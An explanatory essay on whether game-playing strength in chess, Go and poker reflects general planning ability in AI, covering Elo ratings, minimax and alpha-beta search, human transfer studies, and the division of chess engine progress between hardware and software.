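# Does strength at chess, Go and poker show general planning ability in AI?

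## What the question means, and why chess once seemed to answer it

Between 1997 and 2019, computer programs overtook the best human players at chess, Go and poker. Each win revived an argument from the first years of computing about whether playing such a game at the highest level shows that a machine can plan in general. People plan when they move house, run a company or fight a war, and strong chess players have long had a reputation for foresight. If strength at games reflects this wider ability, game results offer an easy and exact way to track AI's progress towards it. Otherwise, a champion program may play its game well without being able to plan more generally.

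The wider ability, open-ended planning, means choosing steps toward a goal when the possible actions, their effects and the measure of success are not all fixed in advance. Officials preparing a town for a flood, for example, have no set list of permitted actions, can only guess how residents will respond to a warning, and may still disagree afterwards about whether the plan worked.

### Measuring strength at a game

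Chess has an agreed number for how good a player is. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted the Elo rating in 1971, and it predicts results between two players from the difference between their ratings. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take A at 2400 and B at 2200. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over ten games A should collect roughly 7.6 points and B 2.4. A lead of 400 points gives E = 10/11, which means odds of ten to one. After the games the ratings move according to how far the results departed from the prediction. If A scores 8 points instead of 7.6, and the federation's multiplier K stands at 10, A gains 10 × 0.4 = 4 rating points.

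In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan gives a chess rating of 2200 as the informal threshold for a master and 2500 as the requirement for a grandmaster. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in May 2014.

The rating formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A rating therefore measures a player's strength only relative to a pool of opponents who have played one another, directly or through a chain of common opponents. When two pools seldom mix, their ratings become less comparable, and Regan notes proven drift between FIDE's ratings and those of national federations. A 2400 rating in chess can't be compared with a 2400 rating in Go. Outside the game there is no opponent's rating to put into the formula, so it can't predict how well a player would handle a task such as preparing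 a town for a flood.

### Search, evaluation and simulator

An engine is a program built to play one game or a family of games. The basic design of a chess engine comes from *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), by Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The design combined three components that recur throughout the history of game-playing programs.

A simulator is a model that gives the state that follows from each action. For chess it is small and exact because it consists of the rules, which completely determine the position that follows from any legal move. An evaluation is an estimate of how good a position is, made without playing it out. Shannon's sample formula counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each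 legal move available, and takes White's total minus Black's. Shannon offered these weights as rough guesses. Suppose White has an extra knight, Black has two extra pawns, White has one more doubled pawn than Black, and White has five more legal moves. The evaluation is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +1, or about a pawn in White's favour.

The remaining component is search, which works out what could follow from each possible move before choosing one. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions. The simulator generates these positions and the evaluation scores each one. High scores favour White, so Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. The lowest score is +1 after White's first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first. Even if one reply to the second move would leave White a queen ahead, it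 would not affect the choice, because a competent opponent would not play it. A deeper search repeats this alternation, taking the maximum score where White moves and the minimum where Black does. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

A chess program needs an evaluation formula because it cannot follow every line to the end of the game. Shannon calculated that with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The program therefore has to stop earlier and estimate, and it has to choose the stopping point with some care. If it stops halfway through an exchange of queens, the formula shows one side a queen ahead when the other is about to recapture. Shannon proposed following forcing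 lines until the position becomes quiet and applying the formula there.

This is planning in a legitimate sense of the word. The program represents possible futures, compares them, accounts for an opponent with the opposite goal, and acts on the result. It remains unclear how much the structure of the game simplifies the task.

### What chess supplies

Shannon picked chess partly because the problem is "sharply defined" in its moves and goal. The rules never change during a game, so the simulator is never wrong. The legal moves form a short list that a program can generate mechanically, whereas the flood officials have to think of their options first, and the best one may be something nobody has proposed. Checkmate settles who won a chess game, but somebody has to decide how to weigh lives, money, disruption and public trust when judging the town's success. A chess program can also play as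 many practice games as its owners will pay for, each from the same starting position, and losing does no harm. A serious flood may come only once in a generation, and the next one will differ from the last.

Practical problems fall between these extremes, as the examples in Shannon's paper show. He thought chess "perhaps of no practical importance" but hoped that solving it would help solve other problems, including designing electrical filters and relay circuits, routing telephone calls, translating between languages, making strategic decisions in simplified military operations and orchestrating a melody. Filter design is rather like chess, because an engineer can calculate what a proposed filter will do and measure how well it works. But nobody can exactly simulate an audience's response to a melody. Shannon saw part of this difficulty, since he expected solutions to such problems to vary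 continuously in quality instead of being simply right or wrong.

### Four meanings of "tracks"

Much of the disagreement about games and planning comes from people using one word for different claims. "Game strength tracks planning ability" can mean any of these:

1. **Transfer of the trained system.** The same trained program, unchanged, also does well at other tasks. Someone would show this by taking a champion chess program, giving it a delivery schedule to arrange, and getting a good schedule back.
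2. **Transfer of the method.** The same algorithm, retrained or rebuilt, works on other tasks. Shannon's wedge is a claim of this kind. It would hold if minimax, or some descendant of it, turned out to help with routing telephone calls, even though the chess program itself could never route one.
3. **Correlation across systems.** Systems that are better at a game also tend to be better at other tasks. To test it, a researcher could give twenty AI systems a chess rating and a score for planning projects, and see whether the two rankings agree.
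4. **Trend evidence.** The pace or the causes of progress in games help to forecast progress in general AI. A forecaster who measures how much faster computers added to chess ratings, and then predicts what faster computers will add elsewhere, relies on this.

The claims are largely independent. A method can spread through industry even if each program built with it is useless outside its own task. Two abilities can rise together across a set of systems because the larger systems are better at everything, even if neither ability contributes to the other. Chess ratings might track hardware progress well without measuring planning at all.

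### What the pioneers expected

People saw chess as a test of thought long before computers existed. The historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, describes a tradition that treated chess as the summit of human intellect and skill at it as a strong sign of general intelligence. Writers from Benjamin Franklin to Goethe used the game as a metaphor for war, politics and commerce. Shannon adopted a careful version of the premise, writing that people generally think skilful chess requires thinking. A machine that played well would therefore force us either to admit that mechanised thinking is possible or to restrict our concept of thinking.

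In a 1958 survey of existing chess programs, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, treated the programs as "an indication of current progress" in building intelligent mechanisms, an early case of trend evidence. They also thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", a line that Ensmenger quotes. They assumed that a strong program would have to select the few promising moves, as people do, because exhaustive search was hopeless, and that whatever made it good at selecting would be useful elsewhere. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

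Simon's date was off by three decades, and his assumption about method was also wrong. In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost the opening game of a match against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue but won overall. Simon then conceded in a New York Times report, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, that he had not expected machines to match people through brute force rather than selectivity.

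The most quoted comparison from this period is between chess and the fruit fly. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence in about 1965, and John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named the field, made the phrase famous. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, suggested that Kronrod may have used it to placate physicists who resented the computer time he spent on a chess match. The comparison still has a serious basis. Geneticists study fruit flies because they breed a new generation in two weeks, thousands of them can live in a bottle, and what they reveal about heredity applies to other species. On this view, chess is a convenient place to discover mechanisms of thought that matter elsewhere. The claim is that the method transfers, which depends on researchers actually looking for such mechanisms.

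McCarthy came to think that they had stopped looking. One of his examples is an endgame in which White should walk the king around a wall of pawns to capture a pawn on the far side. In 1974 Hans Berliner, a chess master and computer scientist, had used the position to argue that programs lacked any global plan. At the 1989 computer chess championship McCarthy asked participants to try it. Every program found the answer within twenty seconds by brute force, helped by a table of positions it had already examined. A person solves it differently, McCarthy argued. The player notices that Black's king must stay within eight particular squares to stop another white pawn from promoting, concludes that its exact moves do not matter, and treats the whole march as a single step. If White's king started several squares further away, the march would take longer but the reasoning would be no harder. Only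 the person's method looks like it would help with a plan lasting months.

McCarthy was more critical after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the 1997 rematch. In *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), he wrote that if geneticists had devoted themselves since 1910 to breeding flies for racing, "we would have very fast fruit flies", and he compared computer chess to that. He named three habits of human players that tournament programs did without but that harder problems would require. People discard most moves without examining them, reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position, and divide a position into parts that they think about somewhat separately before considering how the parts interact. He thought people could play chess on a board 8 squares by 32 nearly as well as on a normal one, while the programs of the day would be unable to search deeply.

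The historian Ensmenger similarly argues that the success of minimax drew researchers away from more general techniques and that computer chess produced little fundamental theory. This may undervalue what engineers learned about search, but it does describe the gap between what researchers hoped for in 1950 and what Deep Blue was in 1997.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Any programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and might decline a game because they would rather talk about poetry. He later withdrew this claim. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis compared the prediction with Deep Blue, which could not answer simple questions about chess, such as whether a bishop now on a black square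 will ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is. It could only produce the next move, so its skill did not transfer even to conversation about chess.

In 1996, before Deep Blue had won a match, Hofstadter told the Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared bypassing deep thinking in chess to flying without flapping wings. This was the second of Shannon's two options, restricting the concept of thinking. Simon took the first, saying in the same report that he would call what Deep Blue does thinking. The philosopher John Searle thought the comparison was misplaced because chess, unlike football or war, offers perfect information and has a best move in every position.

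Davis defended part of Hofstadter's position. Kasparov had won the 1996 match by looking beyond the game itself to work out where the machine was weak, then steering play towards those weaknesses. Davis held that a reasoner able to do this has adaptive capacities far beyond one that cannot. Deep Blue's victory the following year showed that chess does not require this ability, but left open how much it matters in less tidy settings, where an existing simulator can seldom reveal a plan's weak points.

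### The evidence from people

The pioneers were generalising from humans, in whom chess skill and general ability do go together, though less closely than the reputation of chess suggests. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, pooled 19 studies covering 26 samples and 1,779 participants. The average correlation between chess skill and four broad mental abilities was 0.24, which means they share about 6% of their variation (0.24 squared). Numerical ability had the strongest link (0.35), and visuospatial ability had a weak one (0.13). For full-scale IQ the average was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero with only six results, although it rose to 0.24 without one elite sample that had a strongly negative correlation.

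The link is also weaker among stronger players. For fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the correlation was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. It was also 0.32 in young people and 0.11 in adults. Some of this difference may come from sampling. Ranked players differ less in rating than chess players in general, and a narrow range shrinks any correlation, just as height predicts little among professional basketball players. The ranked players were also mostly adults, so nobody can separate the effects of skill and age in these figures. With those reservations, the figures fit a common account of expertise in which general ability helps beginners most and specific knowledge matters more later.

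Fewer studies have looked at planning in particular. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, gave the Tower of London, a standard test of planning, to 25 Argentine chess players with an average rating of 2405 and to 25 psychology students who did not play. In the test, the solver must work out how to move balls on three pegs from one arrangement to another. The chess players solved 97.6% of the problems and the students 72.0%. The gap is large, but it comes from two small groups and five problems. Of two earlier studies, one found an advantage for chess players, while the other, which limited thinking time, found none. The Tower of London is also far closer to chess than to preparing a town for a flood, because it has fixed rules, few possible moves and a clear end state.

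Psychologists call the spread of a skill to a closely related task near transfer, and its spread to a loosely related one far transfer. Chess lessons that raised school marks in mathematics would be a case of far transfer. They would also be the nearest human counterpart to transfer of the trained system, in which a system is trained on a game and then tested on something else. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, reported that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on cognitive tests. This could be because chess improves thinking or because better thinkers take up chess. They also reported that children who took chess lessons ended up 0.34 standard deviations ahead of children who did not, with a gain of 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy. *Your move*, a paper on chess and mathematics scores, says the underlying analysis covered 24 studies,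 with 2,788 young people in the chess groups and 2,433 in the control groups.

Most of those studies, however, compared chess lessons with no special activity, and a new and enjoyable activity can temporarily raise test scores whatever its content. An active control group, which does some other new activity, removes that advantage. Only one of the chess studies had such a group, and the effect in that study was 0.10. Sala and Gobet therefore relied on related fields with more data. With active control groups, the benefit fell from 0.25 to 0.03 for music lessons and from 0.18 to 0.05 for memory training.

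A separate trial with nearly 4,000 British children found that chess lessons had no effect on mathematics, literacy or science. In *Is there a link between chess and intelligence?*, an article for general readers, Sala and Gobet granted that flaws in the trial's methods probably invalidate this result, so it adds little evidence on either side. The direct evidence against far transfer from chess was therefore rather weak in 2017, and the evidence for it was even weaker.

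Their explanation is relevant to machines. Skill transfers to the extent that two tasks share elements. Much of a chess master's skill consists of tens of thousands of remembered patterns of pieces, which are useless away from the board.

### Why machines may differ

A correlation found in one population may not hold in another. Among people, strong arms tend to go with strong legs, because health, diet and exercise affect both. A crane can lift more than any weightlifter, but it has no legs. The correlation is still true of people, but it can't be used to predict whether a crane can run.

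Chess skill and general reasoning go together in people because the same brain, with the same working memory and concentration, handles chess problems, school mathematics and family budgets. People also have roughly similar amounts of time to learn, so someone who reaches a high rating after a few years has probably learned quickly, and fast learning helps with many other tasks. A person's chess rating is therefore indirect evidence of abilities they also use outside chess.

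None of these links has to hold for a chess engine. Its builders can supply the rules, evaluation and search that chess needs, leave out everything else, and increase its strength with faster chips or more practice games. The rating then reflects the builders' ingenuity and budget as well as what the program does. The AI researcher François Chollet later built this observation into a definition of intelligence. The correlation between chess and other planning tasks is hard even to calculate for such machines, because most of them cannot attempt a second task.

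Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to reason and act, are a different population. The same network chooses chess moves, writes software and drafts an evacuation plan, so its abilities can have common causes, as a person's do. Researchers have to measure whether its chess and its planning improve together, because they cannot infer this from the human figures, which were modest anyway.

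## Chess engines: ratings over time and the shares of hardware and software

Chess has an unusually long performance record, which people use mostly as evidence of trends. They try to estimate how much of the improvement came from faster computers and how much from better programs. The two are hard to separate because better programs also change how much an engine gains from a faster computer.

### Cutting down the search

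Plain minimax, the procedure Shannon described in 1950, scores every reply to every move, but a program can skip much of that work without changing the result. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the replies to White's first move at +4, +1 and +3. Black would pick the +1, so White can count on +1 from that move. The first reply to White's second move scores −2. That move can therefore be worth no more than −2 to White, which is worse than the first move, so the program abandons it without scoring the other two replies. The first reply to the third move scores −6, so the program abandons that move too. It has scored five positions instead of nine, and it still plays the move that full minimax would have chosen.

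Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score White can already count on, here +1. Beta is the score Black can already hold White to, and it matters in deeper trees. In an example from Regan, Black can hold White to 6 elsewhere in the tree. When the program finds a White move worth 7 in another position, it stops examining that position because Black would never allow it.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. A program that started with White's worst move would have to examine more replies, because it would have only a poor score to compare the other moves with. With ℓ legal moves in each position and a search d half-moves deep (single turns by one player), minimax scores ℓ^d positions. Alpha-beta with the best ordering scores roughly ℓ^(d/2). For 36 moves and eight half-moves, that means a few million positions instead of 2.8 trillion. Regan estimates that with good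 ordering each further half-move multiplies the work by about 6, although 30 to 40 moves are available. The program can therefore look about twice as far ahead for the same effort, with no loss of accuracy.

Two later shortcuts save work at the risk of missing the best move. With late move reductions, an engine searches moves that ranked low in its previous, shallower round less deeply than the rest. With null moves, it lets the side that is ahead skip a turn. If that side is still far ahead, the engine treats the line as decided and goes on to the next. Regan credits the two shortcuts with much of the software gain, and they bring the multiplier below 2. He cites a 2014 test in which a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old one running on hardware fifty times faster.

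Faster hardware is more useful when each extra half-move multiplies the work by a smaller number. To look one half-move further ahead in the same time, a computer has to be six times faster if the work grows sixfold, but only twice as fast if the work doubles.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, relied on speed. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that it examined 200 million positions a second and had 480 specialised processors. Their circuitry, built for chess, generated legal moves and evaluated positions. The team chose the features used in the evaluation and set their weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters. The features covered material, the placement of pieces and pawns, king safety, and tempo, which Regan explains as the ability to make threats and moves that improve the position.

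The team planned its hardware expecting every tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points, according to a passage that Thompson and colleagues quote. In 1990, however, Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from games that engines played against themselves that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. In the same year Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, who went on to build Deep Blue, projected a rating of 3400 for a search of 14 or 15 half-moves. Murray Campbell co-authored both papers. Regan places Deep Blue between the two forecasts. From the quality of the moves in the 1997 match, he estimates that Deep Blue's play merited a rating of 2850, give or take 190, and Kasparov's 2585, give or take 260.

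Very little of what was built for Deep Blue was used after the match. Its special processors could only play chess, and the general-purpose supercomputer around them came from an existing IBM line, whose technology NASA also used on its Pathfinder mission to Mars. Chess programmers moved away from special circuits as well. Once ordinary processors handled 64 bits at a time, a program could store the squares a piece occupies or attacks as a single number, with one bit for each of the board's 64 squares, and update it in a couple of steps. Regan finds that off-the-shelf computers and programs reached championship quality soon after IBM retired Deep Blue, and that smartphones did so a few years later.

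Other engines adopted one of the team's search ideas, the singular extension, which looks further ahead wherever a position's value depends on one move. The method therefore transferred, but only to other chess programs.

### Four decades of ratings

From 1984 to 2023 the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played programs against one another on standard home computers. In 2000 it calibrated its scale with games against people. These were its leaders at the end of selected years:

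| Year | Program | Computer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 6502, 4 MHz | 1631 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 68030, 36 MHz | 2138 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | Pentium, 200 MHz | 2418 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | Athlon, 1200 MHz | 2709 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | Athlon, 1200 MHz | 2935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 3238 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 3366 |
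| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | Ryzen 1800X, 3.6 GHz | 3573 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.26.3 | 3060 Ti graphics card | 3586 |

The top rating rose by 1,942 points between 1984 and 2020, or 54 a year. That is close to the rate in Katja Grace's 2013 report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* summarises the report as finding that chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades, with noisy estimates consistent with hardware supplying about half of the gain.

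Ratings rose steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten years of normal progress. The most notable jump, 303 points in 2008, was worth four years. Both hardware and software contributed to it, as the Swedish testers introduced a faster computer at the same time as a new program, Rybka 3. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points from the change of computer, which leaves roughly 180 points for Rybka 3. Other lists that kept their hardware unchanged also recorded a large jump for Rybka 3.

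AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that engines took about 49 years to pass through the range of human ability. The count begins with a 1957 program rated around 800, a beginner's level, and ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list and passed Kasparov's peak of 2851. The starting rating is poorly supported, since it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec for which AI Impacts could find no source. The end date depends on the choice of machine. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but it was a supercomputer, and narrowly winning a six-game match does not establish a higher rating. In any case, the crossing took decades, and engines then gained almost 700 more points on the Swedish list.

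The largest recent change in design came in 2020, when Stockfish, a free, open-source engine developed by volunteers, adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions. The technique, known as NNUE, came from engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search. Version 16.1 then removed the handwritten evaluation formula, according to the release notes on the chess site Lichess. For version 19, out by September 2026, the Stockfish team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela, an engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero.

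The best engines are now so much stronger than people that their exact ratings mean little on the human scale. The volunteer testing group CCRL (2026) ranked Stockfish 17.1 first on its May blitz list, at 3792. Werner (2026), in another group's March list (*CEGT*), reported the engine Reckless in fourth place at 3612. The independent tester Stefan Pohl fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because engines no longer have realistic human ratings. The 300-point spread between these lists mostly reflects different pools of engines and different anchors. Gains between versions are more informative. The Stockfish team reported gains of up to 46 points for version 17 over 16, up to 46 for 18 over 17, and up to 44 for 19 over 18.

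### Two matches that would separate the causes

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would explain this record. He wanted to know what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and multiplied the effort going into software. Christiano (2021), *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, separates three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. A programmer in 1995 had no reason to write an engine that needed a computer a thousand times faster to play well. If such an engine appears later and wins on a modern computer, part of its advantage comes from suiting that computer and would disappear on an old one.

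Christiano proposed two matches between a leading chess engine from the 1990s and a current one. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter reduces the new engine's computing power until the two are level. This measures how much better software has become at the task the old engine was built for. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter increases the old engine's computing power until it catches up. This measures the combined effect of better software and a better fit to modern hardware. In Christiano's illustration, the new engine wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Software would then be 100 times more efficient at the old task, and the remaining factor of 100 would come from adaptation to bigger machines.

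He also wanted to exclude, or at least measure, anything that large computers had produced in advance, such as endgame tables and learned evaluations. These aids look like software when an engine uses them, but producing them took hardware, so crediting them to human ingenuity overstates how much research improved the engines. The problem has grown with every network since 2020.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the forum user hippke (2021) ran Rebel 6, a descendant of a 1992 championship winner, against Stockfish on a current computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the gap in strength could not be measured from the results. From the two engines' existing ratings, hippke expected to need up to 2,199 games for a first draw and about 15 days of computing to collect ten draws, and had no good computer available at the time.

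*The future of computer chess* (2025), a forum thread, discusses a later test with more extreme odds. Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from June 2005, played a version of Stockfish from April 2020, before Stockfish had a neural network. Both ran on 2020 hardware, and Stockfish won easily even though Fruit had 1,000 times as much time. One participant estimates that the speed of a single processor core rose less than tenfold over those fifteen years, so on this evidence software contributed far more than hardware. Another objects that much of the software gain was "hardware enabled", since programmers could not have used large tables or very fast searches before the memory and speed existed. The reply was that this Stockfish would have run well on a 2005 computer. Christiano's match on old hardware, with this Stockfish playing Fruit at normal speed on a 2005 computer, could settle their dispute.

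### What a doubling of compute is worth

Dividing the credit for rating gains between hardware and software usually requires knowing how many points an engine gains when its compute, the amount of calculation available to it, doubles. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (hippke, 2021) finds that this gain depends heavily on how much compute the engine already has, although chess programmers often quote a figure of 70 points.

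The test used Stockfish 8, from 2016. It began at 17.5 million positions per move, for which CCRL gave a rating of 3302, and played against a copy of itself with half the time. That copy then played another with half as much again, and so on for twelve halvings, with 100 games per step at first and 1,000 later. Single steps jump about, so the results are clearer in groups of four halvings, each a sixteenfold cut:

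| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 101 |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 225 |

In the comments on Christiano's proposal, hippke gives the same pattern in round numbers. Doubling compute adds about 300 points at very low compute, about 30 after some ten doublings, and 70 in between. Engines also differ in how soon the gain shrinks. Stockfish 8's gain per doubling fell below 70 points at about 1 million positions per move, while another experimenter's data for Houdini 3 show its gain falling below 70 only above 4 million.

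These measurements also supply part of Christiano's match on old hardware. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on a good 1997 home computer, whereas home computers running programs of their own time reached it only around 2006. According to the table, Stockfish 8 needed roughly 100,000 positions per move. Deep Blue at top speed would have examined 36 billion in three minutes, a typical allowance for one move. The ratio of several hundred thousand is very rough, because CCRL's scale is not tied to human ratings and the machines counted positions differently, but Deep Blue's speed was clearly not the only way to reach that level.

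### Dividing the credit

After giving up on Rebel, hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor searched 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, so hardware became about eight times faster. Eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points, but it needed 32 times the compute to play level with Stockfish 13.

To find hardware's share of the progress, hippke divided 189 points by two estimates of the total. The versions were 379 points apart in CCRL's tests, which cover many engines, and 631 apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, which play new versions against old ones. From this, hippke concluded that hardware explains 50% or 30% of progress, depending on the total used, and software explains the rest.

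That calculation assumes, probably wrongly, that the gap between the versions already includes the hardware gain. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, explains that the group adjusts its time limits to match one reference processor, which gives old and new engines about the same compute. If the same held for the figures hippke used, the 379 points measure software alone, and the hardware gain comes on top of them. Going from Stockfish 3 on a 2013 computer to Stockfish 13 on a 2021 computer is then worth 379 + 189 = 568 points, and hardware's share is a third. Counting in doublings gives a similar share, because software's factor of 32 is five doublings and hardware's factor of 8 is three, so hardware supplied three of the eight, or 38%. If the software gain is instead the team's 631 points, hardware's share falls to 23%.

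Even the corrected figures are rough. They assume that faster hardware helps Stockfish 13 as much as Stockfish 3, although stronger engines generally gain less. The data are also slightly inconsistent, because returns should have fallen with each doubling, but the first three doublings added 189 points, or 63 each, which leaves 190 for the last two, or 95 each. And hippke played only fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

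An older comparison instead gives hardware the larger share. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) reports a test by Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty. On the same computer, Hyatt's 2010 version was 360 points stronger than his 1995 version. Over the same period, computers became about 1,000 times faster, which is ten doublings. Hyatt had found that each doubling gave Crafty about 80 points, so hardware should have added 800 points, more than two thirds of the total. The test measured the 360 points directly, but the 800 is an estimate that assumes the tenth doubling adds as much as the first. Hyatt doubted that the 1995 Crafty was really 1,100 points weaker, but he expected the ratio to hold up.

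Software's share of the gains is larger for Stockfish than for Crafty, and the difference probably reflects, in part, a real change between the two periods. Hyatt's figures imply ten doublings from hardware in about fifteen years and the equivalent of four or five more from software. From 2013 to 2021, hardware supplied only three doublings and software the equivalent of five. Processors were improving more slowly, and Stockfish, unlike Crafty, had a network of volunteers who lend their computers to test every proposed change. The choice of engine also affects the proportions, because Crafty's figures leave out the progress of rivals such as Rybka.

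The Swedish list gives another rough check. From 2001 to 2007, its top engines ran on the same type of computer and gained 226 points, or 38 a year, from software. From 2008 to 2016, they ran on another type and gained 128 points, or 16 a year. The top rating rose 697 points between 2001 and 2017. If the 2008 change of computer was worth 120 points, and the 2017 change at most the 40 points by which the top rating rose that year, then hardware accounts for at most 160 of the 697. That is less than a quarter, well below the half that Grace attributes to hardware over a longer period.

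Thompson and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They compared the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the compute each used. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more points, about 73 per doubling, and differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. That 88% includes gains from better ideas about search and evaluation, which accumulated over the same decades as compute grew, so it is not hardware's share of the progress. The remaining 12% covers only improvements unrelated to compute. The same paper mentions hippke's earlier finding that a modern engine could play at Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer, which would hardly be possible if software had contributed so little.

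Some of the disagreement comes from the Elo scale. The Stockfish team keeps a change if it improves results against the existing version, so its tests may favour improvements that work best against similar engines. This would explain why a gain of 631 points in the team's tests fell to 379 against a wider field. Draws also compress the top of the scale. On the hobby testing site SCCT, 92% of games between closely matched engines were draws. Regan describes how draws can create a ceiling. If an engine drew 90% of its games against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, the opponent would score 0.55 per game, which is a lead of only 35 points under the Elo formula. Longer time limits bring engines closer to that ceiling, so the same improvement adds fewer points in slow games than in fast ones.

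Measuring progress by how much extra calculation the weaker engine needs to match the stronger one avoids some of this. By that measure, software progress has slowed less than the ratings suggest. The Stockfish team says that version 17 analyses at least six times faster (more than two and a half doublings) than version 14, released about three years earlier, at roughly the same quality.

### What a forecaster can take from it

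Forecasters of general AI want to know whether progress would continue if chips stopped improving. In chess it probably would have, but more slowly, since ratings kept rising in years when the Swedish testers did not change their computers. However, programmers still used newer and faster machines to develop and test those engines. Thompson and colleagues are more pessimistic. They find that steady gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration require exponentially growing compute, and they expect progress in many areas to slow as extra compute becomes more expensive.

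Christiano's question, about the return on software research, needs a measure of effort as well as results. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, tried to provide one for Stockfish. They call software efficiency A and research input I, and use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant, β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort. The long-run return is r = λ/β, so doubling input eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^r. They measured input as the number of tests completed each day on the volunteer network, and efficiency by converting Elo gains into equivalent compute. They found β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, so r is about 0.82, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the number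 of daily tests would eventually make the engine about 1.8 times as efficient. Dividing efficiency growth of 55% a year by input growth of 23% a year gives 2.4, which is about three times too high because this method only works once both growth rates are steady.

In the scenario Christiano had in mind, the software does the research, so research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. Replacing I with A in the equation then gives a growth rate that varies as A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up by itself if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1. The Stockfish estimate is below 1, but by little more than one standard error, so both outcomes remain possible.

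The measurements behind it are also open to question. The efficiency series counts every 99 Elo points as a doubling in efficiency. By that rule, the 631 points between Stockfish 3 and 13 make the newer version 82 times as efficient, but hippke's matches gave a factor of 32. Erdil and colleagues warn that the causation may be reversed, with more effort going into the engine when progress looks promising. Running more tests per day takes more computing, so part of the apparent software progress came from hardware. The test count omits the work of the shogi programmers who began the largest single improvement, the neural evaluation of 2020.

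One commenter on Christiano's post makes a broader objection, arguing that people chose chess for study because its record is so consistent, and that a field with such a long history must be one where progress was slow. In other fields, a single paper may cut the compute a problem needs by twenty orders of magnitude, or programmers may have found a good method decades ago and gained only from hardware since. The commenter describes progress in computer chess as an accumulation of small, game-specific tricks, which makes it a poor guide to fields where breakthroughs matter.

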